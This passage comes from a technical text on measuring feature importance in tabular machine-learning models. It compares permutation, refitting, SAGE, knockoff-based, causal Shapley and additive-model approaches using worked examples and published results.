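| Leaving out and refitting | How much accuracy would a new model lose without the column? | 1 | 0.19 |
| Column used alone | How much can the column predict by itself? | 1 | 3.61 |
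| SAGE | How much of the model's total accuracy should the column get credit for? | 1 | 1.9 |

Conditional permutation gives twice the refitting figure because it replaces the missing part of $x_1$ with a random value, while the refitted model uses that part's expected value.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) matches some of these questions to decisions. The value a column adds beyond all the others is suited to decisions about buying more data. A column's value on its own is suited to finding a cheap stand-in when the full set of columns isn't available. Shapley importance is suited to dividing credit among several correlated measurements that record the same thing.

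Refitting can understate the importance of features that carry overlapping information. Dropping either feature in the example reduces performance by 0.19, but dropping both reduces it by 3.8, ten times the sum of the separate reductions. If the two columns were exact copies, each would have an importance of zero, and an analyst who deleted every column with a zero would lose all the information the two shared. An analyst can detect this by removing correlated columns together as well as one at a time. Refitting also requires a new model for every column, although a tabular foundation model needs only another pass with the column missing from the labelled rows.

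### What a model does with shuffled rows

The figure of 2 assumes that the model still adds its inputs correctly when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, a combination that hardly ever occurs. A linear model does this, but a flexible one may not. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

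A simulation tested the consequences on tables with ten features and 2,000 rows. The outcome was a weighted sum in which the first five features each had a weight of 1 and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked them above the other three with the same weight, and often above the ninth. The linear model's ranking stayed correct. Larger samples removed the error for weak correlations but only reduced it for strong ones.

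A smaller experiment shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ was a correlated feature with no effect. The data lay along a diagonal band, leaving corners such as the one with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ almost empty. To predict in that corner, each tree in the forest averaged training rows from one end of the band or the other. Different trees used different ends, so the forest's prediction there varied with $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many rows into these corners, which made $x_2$ appear important. Neural networks failed differently. When trained on different samples, they gave widely differing predictions away from the data.

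Hooker and Mentch ranked the 14 features in a table of hourly bicycle rentals in two ways. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its column and kept the same random forest, but quite low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled column. Other columns, such as the season, probably carry much of the same information. Someone choosing columns from the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher in the second.

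Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found a more extreme case in the Boston housing data. They fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of columns, which explained 92% of the variation in house values on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so a model that always guessed the average would have had a far smaller error. The increase is therefore too large to measure the information in the zoning column, and comes from products of values that never occur together.

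Shapley values computed by mixing rows in the same way had the same problem. For one house with a predicted value of 6,000 dollars, SHAP attributed 448,000 dollars to the property tax rate, and one of the composite rows had a predicted price of about minus one million dollars. A random forest trained on the same data was hardly affected, because its predictions are averages of observed prices and can't fall outside the observed range. An analyst can check a permutation importance before trusting it by plotting the model's predictions on the shuffled rows to see whether they are still possible prices.

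### Replacing a column without breaking its correlations

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, proposed conditional permutation after finding that ordinary shuffling favors correlated columns. A version that suits tables with both numeric and categorical columns divides the rows into groups where the column has a similar distribution and shuffles it only within each group. For income, the groups might be combinations of age range and job type.

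Borgonovo and colleagues' method for numerical columns doesn't need groups:

1. Convert every column to normal scores by rank, as a Gaussian copula does.
2. Predict the chosen column's scores from the other columns with a regression.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale.

In the two-feature example, the prediction errors have a variance of 0.19, and exchanging them between rows raises the model's error by 0.38. On the Boston data, the importance of zoning fell from 220 to 0.72 with one version of the method and to 54 with another, which draws the replacements differently. So the remedy depends heavily on how well the analyst can model the relationships between columns.

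Borgonovo and colleagues call unrestricted permutation flawed, but their results combine an artefact with a change in what is measured. The 220 for zoning is an artefact. In their rerun of Hooker and Mentch's test, however, the value they treat as the truth for the first feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9, just as 2 falls to 0.38 above. If a linear model still gives 0.167, that value correctly measures how much the model depends on the feature.

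### Knockoffs and conditional predictive impact

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a column that has the same relationships with the other columns but carries no additional information about the outcome. Swapping any column with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution unchanged. If a real column predicts no better than its knockoff, the analyst has no evidence that the real column adds anything to the other columns.

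Conditional predictive impact turns this comparison into a statistical test. The analyst trains the model only once, replaces one column of the test data with its knockoff, and records how much the error changes for each row. A paired t-test then shows whether the average change is larger than chance would explain, and the result comes with a confidence interval.

The usual knockoff generator assumes normally distributed columns, so it can't produce valid categories, such as a region or occupation. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (Blesch, Watson and Wright, 2022) solves this with sequential knockoffs. The generator takes one column at a time and predicts it from all the other columns and the knockoffs already made. It then draws the column's knockoff values from a normal distribution if the column is numeric, or from the predicted probabilities if it is categorical.

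They tested it on simulated data with two categorical columns of ten levels and two numerical columns. One column of each type mattered. With sequential knockoffs and a random forest, the test detected the relevant categorical column about 90% of the time at 2,000 rows. Normal knockoffs on yes-or-no columns reached only about 50% at 7,000 rows, and knockoffs from a neural network about 70%. All three kept false alarms near the intended 5%. The simpler knockoffs also worked well with two categories instead of ten, so sequential knockoffs matter most for columns with many categories, such as occupation.

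Blesch and colleagues also predicted the prices of 4,463 round diamonds. A round diamond's weight in carats is close to its length × width × depth × 0.0061, with the dimensions in millimetres. Permutation importance and SAGE gave high scores to the weight and all three dimensions. Conditional predictive impact, LOCO and shuffling within groups gave high scores to weight, colour and clarity. Once the weight is known, the length adds little information about the price, but the colour adds a good deal.

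The weight summarises the dimensions, but the dimensions also determine the weight, so a strictly conditional measure should give weight a low score too. Its high score may come from the forest, which can use one column more easily than it can reconstruct a product of three. It may also come from the knockoff generator, whose linear regressions can't reproduce that product exactly. A conditional score depends on what the model and the generator can learn from the remaining columns, not only on what those columns contain.

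### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE to avoid judging a column only when all the others are present or only when none are. Its value function is the reduction in expected error from knowing the features in S:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\bar f, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

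Here ℓ is the loss (such as squared error), $\bar f$ is the model's average prediction, and $f_S$ is its expected output when only the features in S are known. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ reduces the error by 3.61 when it is added first and by 0.19 when it is added second. Its SAGE value is the average, 1.9, and the two features' values add up to the total reduction of 3.8.

Like marginal Shapley values, SAGE values don't depend on a column's scale. They can be negative when a column makes predictions worse, which you can't see from the average size of local attributions. Covert and colleagues define $f_S$ with conditional expectations, but their software samples the unknown features marginally, so in practice SAGE evaluates the model on implausible rows, as permutation importance does.

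To test the scores, the team drew several thousand sets of columns for each of five datasets and trained a new model on each set. They then correlated the models' performance with the summed importance of their columns.

| Method | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.861 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.957 | 0.858 |
| Leaving out and refitting | 0.978 | 0.262 | −0.037 |

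As expected, refitting did badly where many columns overlap. Permutation importance came within a few thousandths of SAGE on all three datasets, so it would have worked almost as well for this purpose with much less computation.

Sarpong and Commey caution against using a global Shapley score to select features, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. For example, if a model computes $2x_1 + x_3$ from independent features with variance 1, and the table also contains an exact copy of $x_1$, then with conditional expectations $x_1$ and its copy score 2 each and $x_3$ scores 1. Selecting the two highest-scoring features would keep $x_1$ and its copy, which together account for 4 of the total variance of 5, while $x_1$ and $x_3$ account for all of it.

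### Confidence intervals for conditional SAGE

A ranking computed from a few hundred rows may change when it is computed from a different few hundred, yet most software for conditional Shapley importance gives no valid measure of this uncertainty. The September 2026 paper *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* derives confidence intervals for a version of SAGE that measures squared distance from the model's full prediction.

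The method splits the rows into three parts and uses two of them to estimate how the columns are related. For each row in the third, it draws the unknown features 20 times and averages the model's outputs in two groups of ten. It then multiplies the errors of the two averages, so that their independent sampling noise cancels on average. Squaring the error of a single average would also square the noise, which would make the result too large. The method repeats this with each part in turn, and the importance is the mean over all rows, with the usual standard error of a mean.

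With five independent features and 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulations. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and more data lowered it further.

| Rows | Actual spread of the estimate | Reported standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

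These figures are for the first feature, in separate runs at a correlation of 0.9. The estimates were centred on the right value, but their spread hardly shrank as the reported standard error fell. For columns with correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends either reporting a single importance for the group or estimating the standard error by repeated resampling. Caution seems sensible well below that level, since coverage for the second feature had already fallen to 78% at a correlation of 0.6.

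The paper also applies the method to house values in 2,000 Californian districts and finds all eight columns significant. Four of them count rooms, bedrooms, households and people, which all grow with the size of the district. The intervals for these four are probably too narrow, but even the weakest of the eight columns is more than nine standard errors from zero, so it would still be significant if the standard errors were three times as large.

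A narrow interval also doesn't show which version of SAGE to use. In another simulation, the model was $2x_1 + x_3$, and an unused feature $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The conditional importance of $x_2$ is 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 runs. The marginal importance of $x_2$ is exactly 0, and its interval excluded zero in 5% of runs.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

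A partial dependence plot is the most common way to show whether risk rises or falls with income and where it levels off, which an importance score doesn't show. To make the plot, we set income to one value for every row in the data, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. Like marginal Shapley values, this method combines each income value with the age and occupation in every row, so it uses predictions for implausible rows.

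Averaging the predictions only for people who really have a given income avoids those rows but mixes up the columns. If high earners are also older, the curve for income includes the effect of age. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid both problems:

1. Divide the column's range into intervals.
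2. For the rows in each interval, compute the prediction with the column set to the interval's upper edge, subtract the prediction at its lower edge, and average the differences.
3. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Every row moves only a short distance, and subtracting two predictions for the same row removes the effect of its other columns. The table compares the three curves, without their constants, for the two correlated features used above.

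| Model | Partial dependence on $x_1$ | Average prediction at each $x_1$ | Accumulated local effect of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1$ | $1.9x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_1 x_2$ | flat | $0.9x_1^2$ | $0.45x_1^2$ |

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects agree for the sum but differ for the product, even if the model extrapolates perfectly. In the product, raising $x_1$ raises the output for rows with a positive $x_2$ and lowers it for rows with a negative $x_2$. Partial dependence averages over all rows at each value of $x_1$, so these effects cancel. The accumulated curve is U-shaped because rows with a high $x_1$ mostly have a high $x_2$ too. It describes the effect of small changes in $x_1$ on rows that have that $x_1$, but no single row would follow the whole curve.

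An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate partial dependence curve for each row, would show the opposite slopes that the average hides. Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each curve that the data support.

Accumulated local effects also take less computation. For 1,000 rows and 50 points, they need 2,000 predictions, while partial dependence needs 50,000. But the method adds up differences in order, and the values of a categorical column such as region have no natural order. The analyst has to choose one, and the shape of the curve depends on that choice.

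Turning these curves into importance scores is harder. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), co-written by Apley, proposes one way to do it. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two others on the ten-feature simulation. One gave values far from the conditional ones, and the other scored the correlated features as if they were independent.

### How well foundation models recover true importance

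If a model has learned the wrong relationships, even a perfect measure of what it uses can mislead an analyst about the world. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether tabular foundation models lead to better feature rankings than older models. They compared TabPFN-3 and a similar network, TabICLv2, with three gradient-boosting programs and an elastic net.

The simulated datasets had 200 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 50 features, with correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of features. In some pairs both features affected the outcome, and in others one was only a proxy for its partner. Another 60% of the features were irrelevant. The outcome was a linear, threshold, nonlinear or purely interactive function of the relevant features. These settings gave 48 scenarios, with 50 datasets each. The researchers could calculate the true importances exactly.

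The table shows averages for the nonlinear outcome. The first row gives the share of important features that a method placed at the top of its ranking. The other rows give the rank correlation with the true importances, computed without the irrelevant features.

| Definition of importance | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used alone, share found | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.77–0.85 |
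| Left out and refitted, rank correlation | 0.81–0.82 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Conditional SAGE, rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

The foundation models' clearest advantage was in measuring features used alone, but part of it may come from the experiment's design. The researchers tuned each boosted-tree program on the full table and reused those settings, including the number of trees, for models with a single feature. Single-feature models with these settings can easily overfit, and some features got negative importances as a result. Tuning the single-feature models separately might narrow the gap.

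More accurate predictions didn't always produce better rankings. On the interactive outcome, the foundation models' avoidable prediction error was 22% and 27% of the outcome's variance, compared with 40% to 55% for boosted trees. But in the scenario with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, refitting identified 67% of the important features with TabPFN-3, 57% with TabICLv2 and 75% with boosted trees.

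The simulated features were all continuous and normally distributed, so the study does not show how foundation models rank categorical columns, where older tree methods had their best-known failure. The SAGE calculation also used the features' true distribution, which an analyst would have to estimate.

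## Feature groups, causal order and directly readable models

The paper on conditional SAGE recommends reporting one importance for each group of strongly correlated columns. An analyst may know more than the correlations show, for example that a dozen columns describe the applicant's car, that exact age determines an age band, or that one column influences another. The analyst can build this knowledge into the attribution, or fit a model simple enough to read directly, without an attribution.

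### One player for several columns

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of columns instead of single columns. It reveals or hides all the columns in a group together, so it needs v only for sets of whole groups. With 50 columns in five groups, there are 32 such sets, compared with about 10¹⁵ sets of single columns. One-hot columns that encode the same categorical feature are a natural group.

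Grouping also stops duplicate columns from reducing the credit assigned to other features. In the earlier example, where income and spending have a correlation of 0.9 and the model uses only income, adding an exact copy of spending reduced income's conditional value from 0.55 to 0.40. Treating the two spending columns as one player restores it to 0.55.

| Treatment of the columns | Income | Spending | Copy of spending |
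|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate players | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both spending columns as one player | 0.55 | 0.45 in total | |
| Owen values with the same groups | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Owen values, in the last row, divide credit across the groups first and then within each group, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) puts it. They average a column's contribution over only those orders in which the columns of each group come one after another. For column i in a group of s columns, with m groups in all, the formula is

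$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T} \frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!}\,\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(R \cup T)\bigr].$$

Here R ranges over sets of r other groups, with all their columns known, and T ranges over sets of t other columns from i's own group. For a table of 20 columns in five groups of four, each column's Owen value needs 128 terms, compared with 524,288 for the ordinary Shapley value. The Owen values of a group's columns add up to the group's Shapley value. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to keep explanations of events consistent with those of their features.

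### When marginal and conditional values agree

Grouping can also settle the choice between marginal and conditional values. Let A be a set of known groups and $\bar A$ the unknown ones. If the groups are independent of one another, the unknown columns have the same distribution whatever the known values are, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_A = x_A] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_A, X_{\bar A}) \mid X_A = x_A] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_A, X_{\bar A})].$$

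The left side is the conditional value function and the right side is the marginal one. If only one group is independent of all the other columns, the two functions agree when that group is the only one known or the only one unknown. For all the group attributions to agree, every group must be independent of the rest. Columns within a group can be correlated to any degree.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove this result in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). They also show that adding up single-column values doesn't have the same effect. Their example is a model that multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ and ignores $x_1$. All three features average 0, and $x_3$ is independent of the other two. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and all three features equal 1 in the explained row.

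| Calculation | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group as one player, marginal or conditional | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of marginal values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of conditional values | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The conditional sum differs because $x_1$ can serve as a proxy for $x_2$. When $x_1$ is known and $x_2$ is not, revealing $x_3$ raises the expected output by 0.9, and this increase counts toward $x_3$'s attribution.

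Jullum and colleagues prove that the sum of the features' Shapley values equals the group's Shapley value if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In their simulations with linear models, the gap between the two grew with the correlation between groups. They also found a large gap for a model with curved two-feature interactions, even when all the features were independent. The interactions can't explain this gap, because each one joins features from two different groups, and each group gets half of the interaction's effect under either calculation. Sampling error is a more likely cause, since the team estimated the values from 1,000 random draws.

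The agreement applies only to a group's total. If income and spending form a group that is independent of everything else, the group gets 1 under both value functions, but spending's Owen value is still 0 with the marginal function and 0.45 with the conditional one.

### Choosing the groups

Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, group columns by hierarchical clustering. Each column starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two most strongly dependent clusters until it reaches a threshold chosen by the analyst. They measure dependence with the maximal information coefficient, which lays grids over a scatter plot of two columns and measures how much a point's position on one axis reveals about its position on the other. The coefficient is 0 for independent columns and at most 1, and putting a column such as income on a logarithmic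 scale doesn't change it.

Clustering by ordinary correlation can miss such groups. In one test, a column x was evenly spaced from −4π to 4π, and three others contained noisy versions of x², sin x and x/2. Two more columns gave the coordinates of points scattered around a circle, and a seventh, unrelated to the rest, was its own group. Clustering by the maximal information coefficient recovered all three groups, whereas clustering by correlation with the same threshold joined only x and x/2.

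Any measure that compares columns in pairs can also miss dependence among three or more columns. For example, if two columns record independent fair coin flips and a third records whether they match, every pair is independent, but any two determine the third.

The alternative is to group columns by meaning. Jullum and colleagues trained a random forest on data from 10,302 car insurance customers to predict claims, and grouped the columns into personal information, track record and details of the car. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk, while his track record raised it and his car raised it by a smaller amount.

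This explanation is easy to read, but it doesn't show which of the 13 columns under personal information mattered. These include gender, income and distance to work. If one column raised the risk by ten percentage points and another lowered it by ten, the group could score zero. Groups based on meaning are also unlikely to be independent. For example, income affects which car a person buys. The analyst therefore still has to choose a value function. Jullum and colleagues note that there is no standard way to group features and suggest trying several groupings for the same prediction.

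### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Someone who knows that one column influences another can use that knowledge instead of merging the two columns. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Rozenfeld's argument against conditional values used two orders, income before spending and the reverse.

The analyst doesn't need a complete causal graph. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), someone who knows only one root cause can place it first and weight all orders of the remaining features equally.

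*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps every order and changes the value function to

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression for the numbers entered into a model, where changing one entry doesn't change the others. Here it refers to the features in the world, where changing one also changes whatever it causes. Setting spending to 1 raises expected income to 0.9 if spending causes income, but leaves expected income at 0 if income causes spending. The table gives the attributions under different assumptions about the correlation.

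| Source of the correlation | Asymmetric: income, spending | Causal: income, spending |
|---|---|---|
| Income causes spending | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Spending causes income | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| An unrecorded common cause | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |

If income and spending share a common cause, neither precedes the other, so the asymmetric values equal the ordinary conditional ones. The causal values give spending zero, because setting spending would not change income. The shapr package, by Jullum and colleagues, offers both methods. Users must supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, they must also state whether unrecorded common causes affect the features that the order leaves unranked.

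A mistake in the graph can reverse the explanation. Drawing the arrow from income to spending backwards moves 0.9 of the asymmetric credit, or 0.45 of the causal credit, to a column the model doesn't use. The attributions still add up to 1, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error.

### Genes and tumour stage

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, used asymmetric values to measure how much genes matter in predicting relapse of colorectal cancer. They had data on 845 patients, trained a random forest on 676 of them and tested it on the other 169. The forest used the activity of 500 genes, two summaries of gene activity, tumour stage, sex, age and the side of the tumour.

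They measured accuracy with the C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by time to relapse, so 0.5 is chance. The full forest scored 0.754, and a forest trained without the genetic columns scored 0.731. This small difference may understate the genes' contribution, because tumour stage could carry part of their effect. The team therefore assumed that genes influence stage and used a conditional version of SAGE to divide the 0.254 above chance among the features.

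| Measure | Genes | Tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in C-index when left out | 0.023 | not given |
| Symmetric SAGE | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Asymmetric SAGE, genes before stage | 0.173 | 0.062 |

Most of the increase over 0.023 comes from sharing the credit for overlapping information, which symmetric SAGE already does. The causal order adds a further 0.043, but that order is assumed, so the higher figure isn't evidence that genes act through tumour stage. Gene activity can also change as a tumour advances, in which case causation would run partly the other way. The team warns against interpreting the values causally without further assumptions.

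The genes have low importance when it is measured by leaving them out of the model. Van de Wiel and colleagues call this result misleading, which it is as a measure of the genes' biological role. But a hospital that already records tumour stage needs this figure to decide whether to pay for gene tests.

### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid asking an expert for the graph. Their method has four steps:

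1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of columns, removes the link wherever a statistical test finds the two independent given some of the others, and directs as many of the remaining links as it can.
2. A second algorithm estimates each feature's total causal effect on the outcome from regressions along the links.
3. The value function draws each unknown feature from a normal distribution around a linear prediction from its causes.
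4. The method multiplies each feature's Shapley value by its share of the total causal effects, then rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

The PC algorithm assumes that the table includes every common cause of its columns. Even when that is true, the data may not determine the direction of a link. For example, a correlation between income and spending, on its own, fits either direction equally well.

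The fourth step causes problems even when the graph is right. Suppose a model computes 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress, the two features are independent, and a patient is one unit above average on both. The Shapley values are 2 and 1.2. Causal SHAP multiplies them by 2/3.2 and 1.2/3.2 and rescales, which counts each feature's strength twice and gives 2.35 and 0.85. For a patient one unit above average in smoking and about 2.8 units below in stress, the weighted values nearly cancel, so the rescaling divides by almost zero.

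The weights also describe the outcome rather than the model. In one simulation, smoking and stress affected both cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on cancer. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. Zero is correct for coffee's effect on cancer. But an auditor needs to know if the model uses coffee as a stand-in for smoking, and Causal SHAP will never show this.

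Causal SHAP came closest to the reference values on both simulated datasets, but those values came from applying SHAP to a reduced set of causal features, which favours a method that gives the other features zero. The test on two medical datasets added features in order of importance and measured how well the model separated patients with and without the disease. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and 0.6271, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best alternatives. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02.

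### Rules from the database

*RelShap* relies on rules by which one column determines another. These rules are often easier to establish than causal relationships. In its two-column example, $x_1$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, rounded up. Their averages are 4.5 and 2.5. For the model $x_1 + x_2$, a row with the values 8 and 4 has an output of 12, compared with an average of 7.

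| Method | v when only $x_1$ is known | v when only $x_2$ is known | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| *RelShap*'s example | 12 | 8.5 | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 12 | 11.5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

Knowing $x_1$ fixes $x_2$, just as knowing someone's exact age fixes their age band, but knowing only $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its population average. A conditional method would also restrict $x_1$ to 7 or 8 when $x_2$ is 4.

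The paper's general definition is stricter than this example because it allows only rows that satisfy all the rules. Taken literally, it also limits $x_1$ to 7 or 8, which produces the conditional values here. Analysts using the method should check which version their software applies.

The main test used a model that depends only on whether age exceeds 50, except for an artificial term that activates when age and life stage contradict each other. KernelSHAP created contradictions in 31.8% of the sets it evaluated, an estimated conditional method in 4.8% and *RelShap* in none. Only *RelShap* ranked age above life stage for every person, however large the artificial term was. The test shows that *RelShap* avoids rows that break a known rule, but not whether it avoids rows that are merely unlikely, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, when no rule excludes them.

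Finding rules automatically in the data is riskier than taking them from the database's design. If every income in a small file is unique, income formally determines every other column and can receive the credit for all of them. The method also misses any rule with even one exception, such as a data-entry error.

An optional mode that traces rows back to the original tables has a similar weakness. In the paper's loan example, only one applicant is 35, so once the age is known, the mode also fills in that applicant's self-employment and total transactions of 119. Age then gets credit for facts unrelated to being 35. Users can inspect the rules first and should remove any that hold only because the file is small.

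### Models made of readable curves

A generalised additive model avoids some of these choices by restricting the model itself. It predicts with a constant plus one function per column,

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_M(x_M),$$

and the analyst can plot each function as a curve. For a categorical column, the function is a list with one number per category, so it needs neither an order nor separate one-hot scores. A column's marginal Shapley value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height, which the analyst can read off the plot.

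The classic fitting procedure, backfitting, starts with flat curves. It takes one column at a time, subtracts the other columns' current curves from the outcome, and fits a smooth curve to what remains. It cycles through the columns until the curves stop changing.

An explainable boosting machine builds the curves from many small decision trees, each using a single column. It goes through the columns in turn, and each new tree corrects only a small fraction of the remaining error. It then adds up each column's trees to get that column's curve. It can also include functions of two columns, which an analyst can display as heatmaps.

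Pairs of features matter when one changes the effect of the other. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates a feature's effect on its own from the part that depends on the other features. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, and the part that depended on other features changed sign at a body mass index of 30. A heatmap of smoking and body mass index can show this change, which a single number for smoking would hide.

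### When the curves are unstable

Correlated columns can make individual curves arbitrary. Concurvity occurs when some combination of curves for the other columns can reproduce, or nearly reproduce, a curve for one column. Suppose a medical table contains height, weight and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. For every patient,

$$\log(\text{BMI}) - \log(\text{weight}) + 2\log(\text{height}) = 0.$$

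Adding any multiple of these three terms to the three curves leaves every prediction unchanged, so the curve for weight could slope up or down in equally accurate models. A correlation table may not reveal the problem, because body mass index is often only weakly correlated with height.

With weaker dependence, one set of curves fits the data best, but only slightly better than others. For two straight-line effects, a correlation of 0.9 makes the variance of each estimated slope about 5.3 times as large as with uncorrelated columns, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 50 times as large. The estimate of the slopes' sum becomes more precise. An analyst can therefore trust the combined effect of correlated columns more than either curve, which is another reason to report them as a group.

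The fitting procedure determines how correlated columns share an effect. If the lender's form and the tax return always show the same income, backfitting can assign the whole effect to whichever column it fits first and leave the other column's curve flat. An explainable boosting machine alternates between the columns in small steps, so each gets about half the effect.

Linear models can control the split with an elastic net, which adds two penalties to the prediction error:

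$$\lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2.$$

The three formulas compared earlier for the duplicated income columns make the same predictions but have different penalties.

| Weights on form and tax return | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 and −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.0034 |

The lasso uses only the absolute penalty, which rules out the third formula but is the same for the first two. The elastic net adds the squared penalty, which favours the even split. This is why it recovered more of the relevant genes than the lasso in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

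Spreading weight across correlated columns makes the coefficients more stable, but it can also give weight to a column with no effect. Suppose the outcome equals income, and spending has a correlation of 0.9 with income. Minimising the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of squared weights gives income a weight of 0.725 and spending 0.225. These coefficients correctly describe the model, but a reader who took them as facts about the world would overestimate the effect of spending.

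### The cost in accuracy

Enouen and Liu stated in 2025 that additive models with at most two columns per term often reach state-of-the-art accuracy on tables, but the comparisons they cite date from 2022, before tabular foundation models took the lead. No stand-alone additive model is now in the top ten on TabArena. The ranking doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is on a particular table, though, and a lender may accept slightly lower accuracy for a model whose curves it can inspect.

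Enouen and Liu also suggest fitting an additive model as a check on SHAP. If the additive model matches the complex model's accuracy, interactions probably matter little, and one number per feature loses little information. If it is much less accurate, the Shapley values are probably blending interactions that the analyst should examine separately. Matching accuracy alone is weak evidence, because two models can be equally accurate and rely on different columns. Training the additive model to reproduce the complex model's predictions is a more direct test.

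In the colorectal cancer study, a simple, fully linear model reached a C-index of 0.710, compared with 0.754 for the random forest. A third model, which used a small decision tree for the clinical columns and linear gene effects within each branch, reached 0.747. It recovered most of the difference while keeping the clinical part readable, but the exact size of these gaps is uncertain because there were only 169 test patients.

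## Testing whether an attribution is correct and stable

An analyst can check a feature's contribution in an additive model by reading it off the model's curve for that feature. Random forests and neural networks have no such curves, so the analyst has to test the attribution by comparing it with a correct answer.

### Why a real table has no true attribution

For the applicant who earns 40,000 dollars and has no permanent job, the marginal Shapley value of income is −0.2, LIME's coefficient is −0.16, and the slope is 0.02 per thousand dollars. Each number is correct under its own definition. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which properties the user wants an attribution to have.

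Two narrower questions can be answered, although published tests often mix them. The first is whether the software computed the intended quantity, such as the marginal Shapley value for a given set of background rows. For conditional Shapley values, MSE_v helps to check this. The second is whether the intended quantity helps with a particular task, such as predicting how a raise would change the score.

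### Simulated data and planted columns

In a simulation, researchers write the formula that produces the outcome, so they know each feature's effect. But the formula describes the data rather than the trained model. If a network has learned something else, an attribution that describes the network correctly will score poorly against the formula. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by building their networks by hand.

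Knowing the model doesn't determine how to divide credit among correlated or interacting features, so a test on a known model shows only which method comes closest to the definition the test's designer chose. The rival simulations by Janzing's and Aas's teams illustrated this.

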